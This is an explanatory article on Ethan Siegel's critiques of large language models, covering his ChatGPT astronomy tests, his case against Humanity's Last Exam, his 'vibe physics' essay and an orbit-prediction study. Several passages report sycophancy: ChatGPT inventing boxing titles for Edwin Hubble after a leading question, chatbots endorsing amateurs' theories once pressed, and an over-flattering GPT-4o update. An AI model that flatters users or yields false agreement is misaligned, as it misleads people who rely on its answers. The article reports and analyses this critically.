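# Ethan Siegel's critiques of large language models as sources of scientific knowledge

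## Early 2023: Siegel questions ChatGPT about astronomy

Ethan Siegel is an American astrophysicist and science writer. He earned his doctorate at the University of Florida in 2006 with a thesis on cosmology, taught at Lewis & Clark College in Oregon, and has written about science full time since 2018. His column, "Starts With a Bang", began as a blog in January 2008 and now runs in the online magazine Big Think. He uses it to explain physics and astronomy to general readers, often by answering their questions. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also written about the answers such programs give to scientific questions. He mainly objects that they give wrong answers confidently. He also argues that they don't replace expertise or the testing of ideas against measurements.

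ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text, called its training data, to predict the next word. Developers usually train such models further to answer questions. To write an answer, the model estimates how probable each possible next word is given the text so far, adds one of the likelier words, and repeats the process. West (2023) gives an example in *AI and the FCI*. A sentence that begins "after the fight, William hurt" will probably continue with "his hand", while one that begins "after the fight scene, William Hurt" will probably continue with something about an injured actor.

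OPB's *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science* (2023) explained that programmers load a rocket engineer's computer with the equations it needs and test that it behaves as they expect, whereas an LLM forms its own rules from patterns in text. The AI programs in that report did badly at basic rocket science. In early 2023, ChatGPT had no separate step for checking a finished sentence against the world. It therefore produced hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, through the same steps as true statements, and they read just as smoothly.

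### Four conversations

In early 2023, Siegel tested ChatGPT for Big Think in the essay *What happens when an astrophysicist puts ChatGPT to the test?*, which the site Freethink reprinted. He questioned the chatbot on four topics, asked follow-up questions, and was the only judge of each exchange.

Siegel first asked about the boxing reputation of Edwin Hubble, the astronomer who showed that other galaxies lie beyond the Milky Way. ChatGPT answered that Hubble had no notable boxing record. When Siegel then asked a leading question, ChatGPT credited Hubble with boxing titles in 1919 and 1920.

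Those dates fit badly with Hubble's life. According to SNAC's *Hubble, Edwin Powell*, an archival biography, he served as an infantry officer from 1917 to 1919, joined the staff of the Mount Wilson Observatory in 1919 and stayed there until he died. That seems to leave little room for a boxing career, so ChatGPT almost certainly hallucinated the titles.

The record of Hubble's boxing is less clear. Hubble studied at Oxford from 1910 to 1913, and the American Institute of Physics reports that he later said he had fought an exhibition match there against the French champion, and had done well enough for promoters to want to train him for the world heavyweight title. He also told of a duel with a German naval officer. The Royal Astronomical Society's obituary, which MacTutor reproduces as *Hubble RAS*, states the match as fact and names the opponent as Georges Carpentier. Hubble's own story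 was therefore being recorded as fact by the time he died, but even the obituary credits him with only one exhibition match and no titles.

This makes ChatGPT's answers hard to grade. If the boxing story is true, ChatGPT started with a mistake and partly corrected it. If Hubble mostly made the story up, ChatGPT started with a defensible answer and then abandoned it for invented details because the user seemed to want them. The documents favour the second reading, and Siegel's leading question may have led him to give ChatGPT some credit for agreeing with a legend. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Human Intelligence Sooner Than Expected?* (2023) sets out OpenAI's own list of ChatGPT's limitations, which included both "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording. Researchers call giving way to the user "sycophancy", a fault that became central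 to Siegel's criticism in 2025.

ChatGPT's answers did not always follow the user's suggestion, though. In *What Does ChatGPT Know About Science?* (Nautilus, 2023), the physicist Sidney Perkowitz described typing that he thought 2 + 2 was 5, and ChatGPT still politely answered 4. A likely reason is that the training data contain an enormous amount of text about 2 + 2 and very little about Hubble's boxing, so the wording of the question had more influence on the answer about Hubble.

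Siegel's next topic was the cause of meteor showers, which has a standard explanation. A comet sheds dust and grit whenever it comes near the Sun. The grains spread out along the comet's whole orbit, and when the Earth crosses that orbit, at the same time each year, they burn up in the atmosphere. The comet's tail is separate from this debris, since it points away from the Sun and travels with the comet, so the common claim that the Earth passes through the tail is wrong. Of the four topics, this one should suit a next-word predictor best, because many web pages explain it in nearly the same words. A good answer is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond recall.

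### The last total eclipse

Siegel's third topic, the final total solar eclipse, called for some arithmetic. A total solar eclipse can happen only if the Moon looks at least as large in the sky as the Sun. The Moon is drifting away from the Earth by about 3.8 cm a year, so it will eventually look too small to cover the Sun, even when it is closest to the Earth.

To find when it will come, take the most favourable case, with the Earth at its farthest from the Sun and the Moon at its nearest to the Earth. The Sun is then about 152.1 million km away and measures 1.393 million km across, so its distance is about 109 times its own diameter. The Moon, 3,475 km across, can cover it only from within about 109 of *its* diameters, or roughly 379,500 km. At its closest today the Moon comes to about 356,500 km. It must therefore recede by some 23,000 km, which is 2.3 billion cm, and at a constant rate

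2,300,000,000 cm ÷ 3.8 cm per year ≈ 600 million years.

The figure of "about 600 million years" is rough because the rate depends on the tides, which change as the continents move. The distances here are also measured from the Earth's centre, and someone directly under the Moon is about 6,400 km closer to it. Still, the estimate is the sort of answer a reader wants, and calculating it requires only comparing two triangles and doing one division.

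ChatGPT gave the rate, 3.8 cm a year, but did not do the calculation, though the other numbers it needed are in any encyclopedia. The rate alone is only a small part of the answer. This is probably the most informative of the four exchanges because it shows that ChatGPT could state a relevant fact without using it to answer the question.

### Inflation and the hot Big Bang

Siegel's last and hardest topic was how cosmic inflation, a very rapid early expansion of the universe, relates to the Big Bang. ChatGPT answered that the universe began as a singularity, a point of infinite density, about 13.8 billion years ago. It added that people also use "Big Bang" to mean the "hot Big Bang", a hot, dense state about 10⁻³² seconds "after the Big Bang". It also said that inflation explains why the universe looks much the same everywhere and in every direction.

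In his verdict, which Freethink reprinted, Siegel acknowledged that this was an advanced question even for many astrophysicists. He was annoyed that ChatGPT used one name for two different things without acknowledging the conflict. But he credited it with eventually drawing the distinction he cared about, between an old and now speculative definition of the Big Bang (the singularity) and a modern, well-supported one (the hot, dense state).

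His annoyance has a basis in physics. In a universe full of radiation, distances grow in proportion to the square root of time, √t. Extrapolating backwards, they shrink to zero at a definite moment, the singularity. During inflation, distances grow exponentially, as e^(Ht), where H is a nearly constant expansion rate. Extrapolating that growth backwards, distances keep halving without reaching zero at any particular time. If inflation came before the hot, dense state, the √t rule no longer implies that a singularity preceded that state. The 10⁻³² seconds in ChatGPT's answer are counted from that singularity, which inflation puts in doubt. ChatGPT had combined two accounts of the early universe without addressing the inconsistency between them. Many popular articles, and so presumably much of its training data, do the same.

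Siegel ended cheerfully, writing that ChatGPT was "a chatbot designed to learn" and that perhaps it would someday soon be explaining all this to certain astrophysicists in his place. His tone was milder than in his later essays.

The phrase "designed to learn" needs explaining, however. West found that ChatGPT carried nothing over from one conversation to another, and that within a conversation it could draw on about the last 3,000 words. It could use a correction for a while, but Siegel's messages did not change the underlying model as he typed them. Lasting learning happens when a company trains a new version, and OpenAI released one, GPT-4, in March 2023.

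### How much four conversations can show

One invented boxing title proves that ChatGPT could invent things, but four conversations are far too few to estimate how often it did. If two of the four answers had been judged wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 7% to about 93%. That calculation also assumes a random sample of questions, whereas Siegel chose topics that he knew well and that gave ChatGPT chances to make mistakes. Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it gives a poor measure of how reliable a program is on the questions people ordinarily ask.

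ChatGPT's answers can also vary between attempts because the model picks its words partly at random. In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) repeated identical questions to GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's model before GPT-4, and found that about a third of the responses changed significantly within ten tries. Siegel might have received different answers, and written a different essay, if he had asked his questions again.

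### Other tests of 2023

Many others were testing ChatGPT that winter, and their impressions were close to Siegel's. The magazine Astronomy tried it on astronomy questions in late December 2022. ChatGPT's answer for the number of stars that form in the Milky Way each year was about one. The answer reflected a confusion between the number of new stars and the amount of material that goes into them. Most stars are lighter than the Sun, so a Sun's worth of gas usually makes several.

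Big Think also ran a harsher piece, now available on Freethink as *ChatGPT answers physics questions like a confused C student*. Its author asked ChatGPT questions on undergraduate and specialist topics. The replies were long and padded. For simple questions, they usually included the right answer, sometimes alongside wrong ones. For harder questions, ChatGPT would often begin with a correct definition and then get a relationship backwards. It could correctly connect A with B but confuse whether A implies B or rules it out. The author could not predict which questions it would get wrong, and worried that readers who did not already know the answer would believe any reply it gave.

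Perkowitz, in Nautilus, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 recognised E = mc² but said it meant that a large mass turns into a small amount of energy, and corrected this only when he entered the equation again. GPT-4 got it right every time, though its answers became muddled when he challenged it. Both models rejected the fringe ideas he tried, including a faked Moon landing. The physicist Matt Hodgson told him that GPT-3.5 had answered a question about an electron correctly but supported its answer with the wrong equation.

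Unlike these tests, the Force Concept Inventory has a fixed scale. Its 30 multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics are designed to distinguish students who understand the ideas from those who have memorised procedures. Each question has five options, so guessing earns about 6 points. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) reports that ChatGPT scored 18 out of 30 in January 2023, about the level of a student who has just grasped the basics. Some of its mistakes were ones that beginners make, such as assuming that a moving object immediately goes in whatever direction it is pushed.

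West, a physicist at the University of Colorado, then gave both models the inventory, describing the diagrams in words because the public could not yet upload images to either one. GPT-3.5 scored 15, which would put it at the 39th percentile of his own students at the end of a course. GPT-4 scored 28, which would put it above the 96th.

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is clear in their answers to a question about a ball circling on a string that breaks while the ball is moving north. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball leaves in a straight line along the tangent, but then identified that direction as east, brought in gravity, and concluded that the ball would curve to the west. GPT-4 answered that the ball continues north. GPT-4 missed two questions, though one of those answers was arguably correct, since it would have been right if air resistance counted.

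The obvious alternative explanation is that ChatGPT had memorized the solutions. West checked that Common Crawl, a public collection of web text that supplied much of ChatGPT's training data, had not indexed the sites most likely to carry the solutions, and concluded that the model had probably not been trained on them. He could not be certain because OpenAI kept the full training data secret. He had also reworded seven of the questions heavily enough that their difficulty may have changed. In 2024, Siegel took up the question of whether LLMs can go beyond their training data at all.

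West's most useful finding for judging Siegel's method came from outside the inventory. Writing casually as a parent, he told GPT-4 that a big toy truck pushed off the dining table flew farther than his toddler's little sedan, and asked if the truck's bulk was the reason. GPT-4 said it probably was, and talked about momentum. The distance is v√(2h/g), where v is the speed at the table's edge, h the height of the table and g the acceleration due to gravity, so it does not depend on mass. The father probably pushed the truck harder. GPT-4 had correctly answered a closely related question in textbook language. West tried only three such informal prompts, and he notes that other people got better answers with other wording. Even so, the result supports Siegel's conversational approach, because people do not write to chatbots as if they were setting an exam.

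Dacey (2023), in *Will AI chatbots replace physicists?*, took the jump in scores from 15 to 28 as a warning, called the view that physicists had little to worry about "almost certainly misguided", and invited readers to imagine the improvement in 20 years. These tests were obsolete in less than four years. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day.

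## 2024: Siegel's case against Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2023 Siegel judged ChatGPT one answer at a time. By late 2024 he had a general explanation for its failures. He took it mainly from Anil Ananthaswamy, who wrote *Why Machines Learn*, a book on the mathematics of AI. In a July 2024 interview with Siegel, Ananthaswamy granted that learning algorithms can outdo people at narrow tasks, but said they don't generalize to questions outside "the training data distribution", meaning the range of cases the training examples come from.

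Suppose a program can draw only straight lines, and its training data are points on the curve y = x² with x between 0 and 1. The best least-squares fit is y = x − 1/6. Between 0 and 1 its error never exceeds 1/6, even at values of x missing from the training data. At x = 10 the line gives about 9.8, but the right answer is 100. Siegel's own example was face-recognition software trained only on white faces, which would probably do badly with faces from Nigeria or Japan.

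Ananthaswamy cautioned that it was an open question whether larger models would reason better. Siegel repeated the limit in his next essay on the subject but left out this caveat, and he omitted it from his later essays too.

### The argument against the exam

That next essay was Big Think's *Why “humanity’s last exam” will ultimately fail humanity*. It was out by 7 November 2024, when C C (2024) posted extracts on the SciVillage forum. Siegel wrote it after getting a message from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. OpenAI had recently released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Hendrycks told Siegel that o1 matched physics PhD students on various benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing models. He said it was unclear whether such systems were nearing expert level or "merely mimicking without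 genuine understanding". To find out, his centre and the company Scale AI were collecting very hard questions from specialists for a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam.

Siegel objected first to the format, as he understood that the organisers wanted multiple-choice questions. A person who answers such questions correctly in a specialist field has almost certainly studied it, so the score is a fair sign of understanding. A program might reach the same score with a big enough store of facts, and the examiner would see only the chosen options, not the reasoning.

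Siegel then distinguished memory from intelligence, quoting the AI researcher François Chollet's statement that nearly all current AI benchmarks "can be solved purely via memorization". Siegel saw intelligence as the ability to infer something from incomplete information, which a test does not measure if a model can pass it with enough training data. He expected that some LLM would eventually pass, that people would declare success, and that the public would credit the model with abilities it lacked. He did not think a pass would show that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, had arrived.

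This argument doesn't depend on Ananthaswamy's premise. Even if LLMs generalize well, a test graded only on final answers can't show how a model reached them. Siegel didn't separate the two points, though, and most of his examples concern the premise.

### What a wrong answer shows

Siegel gave four examples of LLM failures. LLMs struggled with the newer slang term "wap". They also misidentified the roller skater in Michael Jackson's 1987 video *Bad*, who is Roger Green. One answer was Wesley Snipes, who is in the video but not on skates. Missing data explains both failures well, since reasoning alone can't supply a skater's name.

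Siegel asked several LLMs for the smallest integer whose square is between 15 and 26. The perfect squares in that range are 16 and 25, so the candidates are −5, −4, 4 and 5, and the smallest is −5. Almost all of them answered 4. When he told them to consider negative numbers, they answered −4, and they reached −5 only after more prompting.

The answer 4 may come from the wording, since people often use "smallest" for the number nearest zero and many school problems involve only positive numbers. It is still wrong by the mathematical definition of order, but a hurried person might make the same mistake. The answer −4 is harder to excuse because −5 is lower on the ordinary reading of "smallest". If the word means nearest to zero, −4 ties with 4, and a careful answer would have pointed that out.

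The training data must have contained many explanations of how negative numbers are ordered, so neither mistake looks like a gap in that data. The models had the relevant fact but didn't apply it, much as ChatGPT in 2023 had the rate of the Moon's retreat but didn't use it to date the last total eclipse. Siegel's follow-up prompts also suggest this, because unless the last one gave the answer away, they added no new facts and only gave the models a reason to check again.

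The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* describes a clearer case of a model not using information it had. Two education researchers gave ChatGPT a version of Plato's problem of constructing a square with twice the area of a given one. The famous solution uses the diagonal of the old square as the side of the new one. If the old side is s, the diagonal is s√2, so the new square's area is 2s². The researchers found that ChatGPT "knew" this solution but used its own approach instead and made mistakes.

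Ambiguity can be just as hard to rule out. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) posed a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit:

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320.

The blogger found seven solutions by hand, and ChatGPT missed some of them. He later clarified that two letters may stand for the same digit. Under the usual convention for such puzzles, where different letters mean different digits, only one of the seven solutions, 15078, is valid. If ChatGPT received the original wording, it may have missed solutions because it reasonably assumed the usual convention, because it searched carelessly, or both.

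Siegel's other example comes from particle physics. The CPT theorem states that the laws of physics stay the same when three changes are made together: swapping every particle for its antiparticle (C), reflecting space as in a mirror (P), and reversing the direction of time (T). The theorem holds if the laws obey special relativity and a few other basic assumptions of quantum field theory. A particle and its antiparticle must therefore have exactly the same mass. Some of the symmetries are broken separately, and the weak nuclear force, for instance, violates P.

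When Siegel asked LLMs "What violates the CPT theorem?", they listed ways to violate it but left out that nothing known does. The omission is serious because a reader would think that physicists had seen violations. But the question assumes that something violates the theorem, and the answers followed that assumption, as ChatGPT's answer had followed Siegel's leading question about Edwin Hubble's boxing. Here too, the missing fact is easy to find in print. Siegel's description of the theorem as "inviolable" needs qualifying because, although the mathematics is secure, experimenters still test whether its assumptions hold in nature.

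Siegel traced all four failures to inadequate training data. He wrote that better data, with a clear example of the question being answered correctly, would fix each one, and that it wasn't clear anything else would. This claim goes well beyond what Ananthaswamy had told him. A question can be absent from the training data and still lie inside the distribution, as the unseen points between 0 and 1 do in the straight-line example. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, far too many for any training set to list, so a program that reliably multiplies random pairs must have learned a method.

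### Five questions for an astrophysicist

In reply to Hendrycks, Siegel sent five questions that he considered unsuitable for the exam, and better than it for that reason:

1. When does the Mészáros effect, the near-halt in the growth of clumps of matter while radiation dominated the early universe, stop being a useful approximation?
2. What did Robert Brout, Alexei Starobinskii, Rocky Kolb and Stephen Wolfram contribute to the idea of cosmic inflation before Alan Guth's famous paper?
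3. What is the case that inflation began from a state without a singularity?
4. Why do mergers of two white dwarfs explain Type Ia supernovae better than a single white dwarf that gains too much mass?
5. What is the shape of the region inside a black hole's horizon that stays causally connected to someone falling in?

The supernova question involves two accounts of how a white dwarf, the dense core that a star like the Sun leaves behind, explodes. A white dwarf can't support itself above the Chandrasekhar mass, about 1.4 times the Sun's mass. In the older account, a white dwarf draws gas from an ordinary companion star until it nears that limit, and runaway nuclear fusion then destroys it. In the merger account, two white dwarfs orbit each other, lose energy to gravitational waves, spiral together and explode.

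The time two white dwarfs take to merge grows as the fourth power of the distance between them, so doubling the distance makes the wait 16 times longer. If the starting distances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is a reasonable approximation, as many mergers happen between 100 million and 1 billion years after the stars form as between 1 billion and 10 billion. If these mergers cause Type Ia supernovae, the supernova rate should therefore fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the stars formed, and the observed rate roughly does. Astronomers have also searched several supernova remnants for the companion star that should have survived under the older account, and found none.

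Some Type Ia supernovae, however, run into hydrogen-rich gas, which is easier to explain if an ordinary star had been supplying gas to the white dwarf. A very good answer would therefore qualify the word "superior" in Siegel's original wording. He was more careful in a picture caption in the same essay, writing that mergers trigger "some, and perhaps most or even nearly all" of these explosions.

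Siegel used such questions to test whether the answerer could introduce the subject, identify the issues that matter, weigh them, and reach a conclusion based on what is physically known. He held that these steps, rather than "the answer" alone, show competence. He reported that LLMs' answers were at best partly correct and covered only the most commonly mentioned aspects. He published neither the answers nor a marking scheme, so nobody else can check his grading.

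Siegel's questions test explanation better than a multiple-choice paper does, but his own objection applies to them too. He wanted a test that no amount of training data could defeat. Any fixed question fails that standard once somebody publishes a good answer, and a model could learn a fluent essay on supernovae as easily as a fact. Human doctoral exams have the same weakness, which examiners address by asking follow-up questions. His black-hole question also fits the format of Humanity's Last Exam better than he acknowledged, because it can be answered briefly with the name of a shape.

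### The finished exam

The organisers published the exam in early 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors on over a hundred subjects. Only 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options each. The rest require an exact short answer, such as a number or a name. Siegel's complaint about multiple choice therefore applies to about 600 questions, and blind guessing on those would earn under 5% of the total marks.

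His deeper complaint applies to all of them. The organisers barred open-ended questions, a rule that would have excluded most of his five. Contributors had to supply a detailed solution with each question, but the grader, an LLM, compares only final answers, so a model can score with bad reasoning. The organisers knew of this problem and encouraged contributors to alter questions that LLMs had answered correctly for faulty reasons.

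The organizers also screened against memorization. Questions had to be original and hard to look up. Contributors tried each one on several leading LLMs, and it went forward only if the models failed or, on multiple choice, did worse on average than chance. About 13,000 questions survived from more than 70,000 attempts, and reviewers with graduate degrees then cut these down in two rounds. The organizers kept a private set of questions to detect models that had memorized the public ones.

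The organisers had already conceded most of Siegel's conclusion about what a pass would mean. Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. Tung Nguyen, a contributor, warned in a Texas A&M article (2026) that high scores on human tests tempt people to see human-level understanding. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) called it "fundamentally misleading" to judge AI by tests of human ability. Siegel's fear about the public was reasonable, and people close to the project shared it, but his essay gives the impression that the organisers would treat a pass as proof of AGI.

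### From 8% to 74.2%

In the early 2025 paper, o1 had the best score on the full exam, 8.0%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason at length before answering, got 2.7%. The organisers acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design, since they had thrown out questions that models could answer. Siegel's own choice of topics in 2023 had a similar bias.

The paper also supports his oldest complaint, that LLMs are confidently wrong. The researchers had each model state its confidence in each answer, then compared that confidence with the share of answers that were right. The typical gap for o1 was 83 percentage points. It was roughly 90% sure of answers that were right about one time in twelve. The screening probably widened that gap by selecting questions that models got wrong, but a well-calibrated model would still have lowered its confidence.

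Scores then rose quickly. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools, meaning that it could search the web and run code, according to a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. In the test with tools, the evaluators blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that the model had looked it up. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2% with tools. Even if Fable 5.2 got every multiple-choice question right, it must also have answered about two-thirds of the others correctly, so multiple choice can't account for its score. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the evaluator Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam among its "legacy" tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

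These scores don't contradict Siegel's conclusion, because he had predicted that a model might pass and argued that a pass wouldn't prove general intelligence. But they are evidence against his explanation of how models improve. The questions were new and hard to look up, and o1's lead over GPT-4o suggests that models improve through longer reasoning as well as more data. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the public questions have been online since early 2025 and later models may have trained on some of them.

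Previously unsolved problems avoid that difficulty because no training set contains their answers. Anthropic reports that its new models solved two open problems in black-hole physics before release. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that one of them concerned the Hawking–Page transition, at which hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space gives way to a black hole. Results like this are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only reproduce relationships already in their data, and they fit Ananthaswamy's caveat much better.

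Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of Siegel's own sample questions on current models. The nearest evidence is from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Occasional errors are enough to cause most of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best models still get easy questions wrong occasionally, but much less often than Siegel found in 2024, and most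 of their failures are no longer on text puzzles like his.

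## July 2025: the essay on "vibe physics"

Siegel's 2024 essay was about a benchmark that the public might misread. His 2025 essay was about people who used chatbots without testing them and came to believe they were close to a discovery in physics.

The term "vibe physics" comes from Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, who used it on an episode of the podcast All-In that Gizmodo dates to 11 July. He said he would follow a topic with ChatGPT or Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the edge of known quantum physics. He described this as "the equivalent of vibe coding, except it's vibe physics", according to Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries*. Vibe coding means telling a chatbot what a program should do and accepting most of the code it writes. Kalanick, who called himself an amateur, thought he had come "pretty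 damn close to some interesting breakthroughs".

He cautioned that Grok could not come up with a new idea itself and that any result needed checking two or three times. He said working with it was "like pulling a donkey" because it kept returning to conventional wisdom and agreed that he had something only after he pushed it enough.

Siegel answered in Big Think with *Why "vibe physics" is the ultimate example of AI slop*, which The Browser's *Marble Physics* dates to 30 July 2025. "AI slop" is a disparaging term for low-quality AI-generated text or images. Siegel used "vibe physics" for non-experts who wrongly think they are near a breakthrough, a belief he called "completely delusional". Others have since used the phrase more neutrally, including Chua (2026) in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, a report from a meeting of professional physicists.

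### From a pattern to a theory

Siegel did credit machine learning with tasks such as finding exoplanets, planets around other stars. When an exoplanet passes in front of its star, it blocks a fraction of the light equal to the square of the ratio of their diameters. A planet the size of Jupiter crossing a star the size of the Sun blocks about 1% of the light, and one the size of Earth blocks less than 0.01%. Astronomers can train a program on brightness records in which they have already sorted real planets from false alarms, then use it to search new records of the same kind.

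Spotting those dips doesn't require knowing why planets orbit stars. Siegel therefore distinguished describing data from deriving the law behind them, and held that theoretical physics requires deriving the law. He also held that a new theory must at least make quantitative predictions, and that somebody must check them against reality. For instance, nobody can test a claim that gravity "emerges from information" until somebody works out a number from it that a measurement from a telescope or a laboratory could contradict.

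A conversation with a chatbot can stop far short of that point without the user noticing. Siegel said this happens because companies build chatbots to keep people talking, and because non-experts can't tell an expert from a confident imitation. The point about non-experts is strong, since a physicist can redo the algebra or remember a measurement that rules an idea out, but anyone else has to go by tone. Tone is a poor guide, as o1's overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam showed.

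### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Sycophancy, which covers flattering users as well as giving way to them, can come out of quite ordinary training. Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From these choices they train a second model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to match the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

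P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developers then adjust the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose two answers are equally accurate but people choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. The difference in score is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the penalty has strength β, fully optimized training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A chatbot that flattered half the time before training would then flatter 98% of the time, even though the raters had only a mild preference for flattery and nobody asked for it. The same pressure can outweigh a loss of accuracy, especially in a subject where the raters can't spot the mistake.

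Siegel wrote that chatbots are "programmed" to coax their users, which suggests that an engineer wrote an instruction to do so. Sycophancy is usually a tendency that the model learns in training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and said that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The difference matters much less to users than to engineers, who can delete an instruction but have to measure a learned tendency and train it away. Siegel was wrong about the usual mechanism, but he had a fair point about the incentive, since companies do have a commercial reason to keep people talking.

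By his own account, Kalanick kept pressing the chatbot until it agreed, and a sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree eventually whether the idea is good or bad. Suppose one in 10,000 breakthroughs claimed by amateurs is real, and that after enough pressing a chatbot endorses 99% of the real ones and 90% of the mistaken ones. Its endorsement would raise the chance that an idea is right only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000.

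### The orbit experiment

For evidence that AI describes without deriving, Siegel relied mainly on an experiment by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They took their question from the history of astronomy. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found three laws in records of where the planets had been:

1. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.
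2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
3. The square of the orbital period T is proportional to the cube of the orbit's average radius.

These laws describe orbits very accurately but don't explain them. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a circular orbit around a star of mass M, setting this force equal to the planet's mass times its acceleration gives

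GM/r² = 4π²r/T², and so T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

This is Kepler's third law, but the constant now contains the star's mass, so astronomers can use the formula to weigh other stars. The same force also explains the tides, which Kepler's laws don't cover.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler would also find the law of gravity behind them, as Newton did. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of 1,000 observations. The model had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial LLMs have. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, and learned to predict the next entry in the sequence as an LLM predicts the next word.

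The model predicted planets' positions very well in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The researchers then examined the model's inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning system tends towards when the data allow several. They trained it further on a few true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. If it had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

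In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's predicted forces. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass, which doesn't include distance. The simulations measure mass in Suns, and no planet exceeds a thousandth of a Sun, so the formula gives almost exactly 0.54 for every planet. The search returns a formula even when it finds no simple rule in the predictions, as probably happened here, so the five formulas shouldn't be read as five theories of gravity.

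A much simpler method recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers gave it the true masses, relative positions and velocities, so the force examples were good enough to find the law. But that method started with exactly the quantities that matter, whereas the transformer had to work them out from coordinates.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the board game Othello, and the result complicates the contrast between describing and deriving. Models trained to predict moves nearly always chose legal ones, but their reconstructions of the board were often wrong in ways that still allowed the same moves. Even so, this training had taught a transformer something useful about the board. It could go on to learn which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

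### The test of three LLMs

Vafa and colleagues also ran a much smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the LLM 450 positions of a planet and the true size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the rest. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting a sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. As with the orbit model, symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them, though the formulas it found were simpler.

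Someone who guessed that the outcomes were forces could have solved the problem with one known value, because the masses stay the same within a system and F = k/r² therefore has a single unknown constant, k. In the researchers' published sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, so r² is about 728 and k is about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so the force must be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

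Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three LLMs. They most likely erred because they failed to recognise where it applied, much as the LLMs of 2024 failed to use what they had learned about negative numbers. Writing out 450 values is also repetitive enough to cause some errors by itself.

### Siegel's reading of the evidence

Siegel's account does not distinguish between these two tests, though they address different questions. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, so its test examined whether a law of nature emerges from data. The law was already in the LLMs' training data, and the researchers tested whether they would use it on an unlabelled problem.

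He also used "foundation model" to mean an underlying law of nature, such as Newton's. In AI research, the term means a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and Vafa and colleagues applied it to their transformer. Siegel asked whether the AI had found such a law and answered that it "quite definitively" had not, which is a fair report of that transformer's result in that test.

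One such case is enough to prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the general law, so Siegel's distinction between describing and deriving holds. The evidence about what LLMs can do is much weaker, because the orbit model was small and was trained on no text about physics, and the direct test of LLMs covered five solar systems and one style of prompt.

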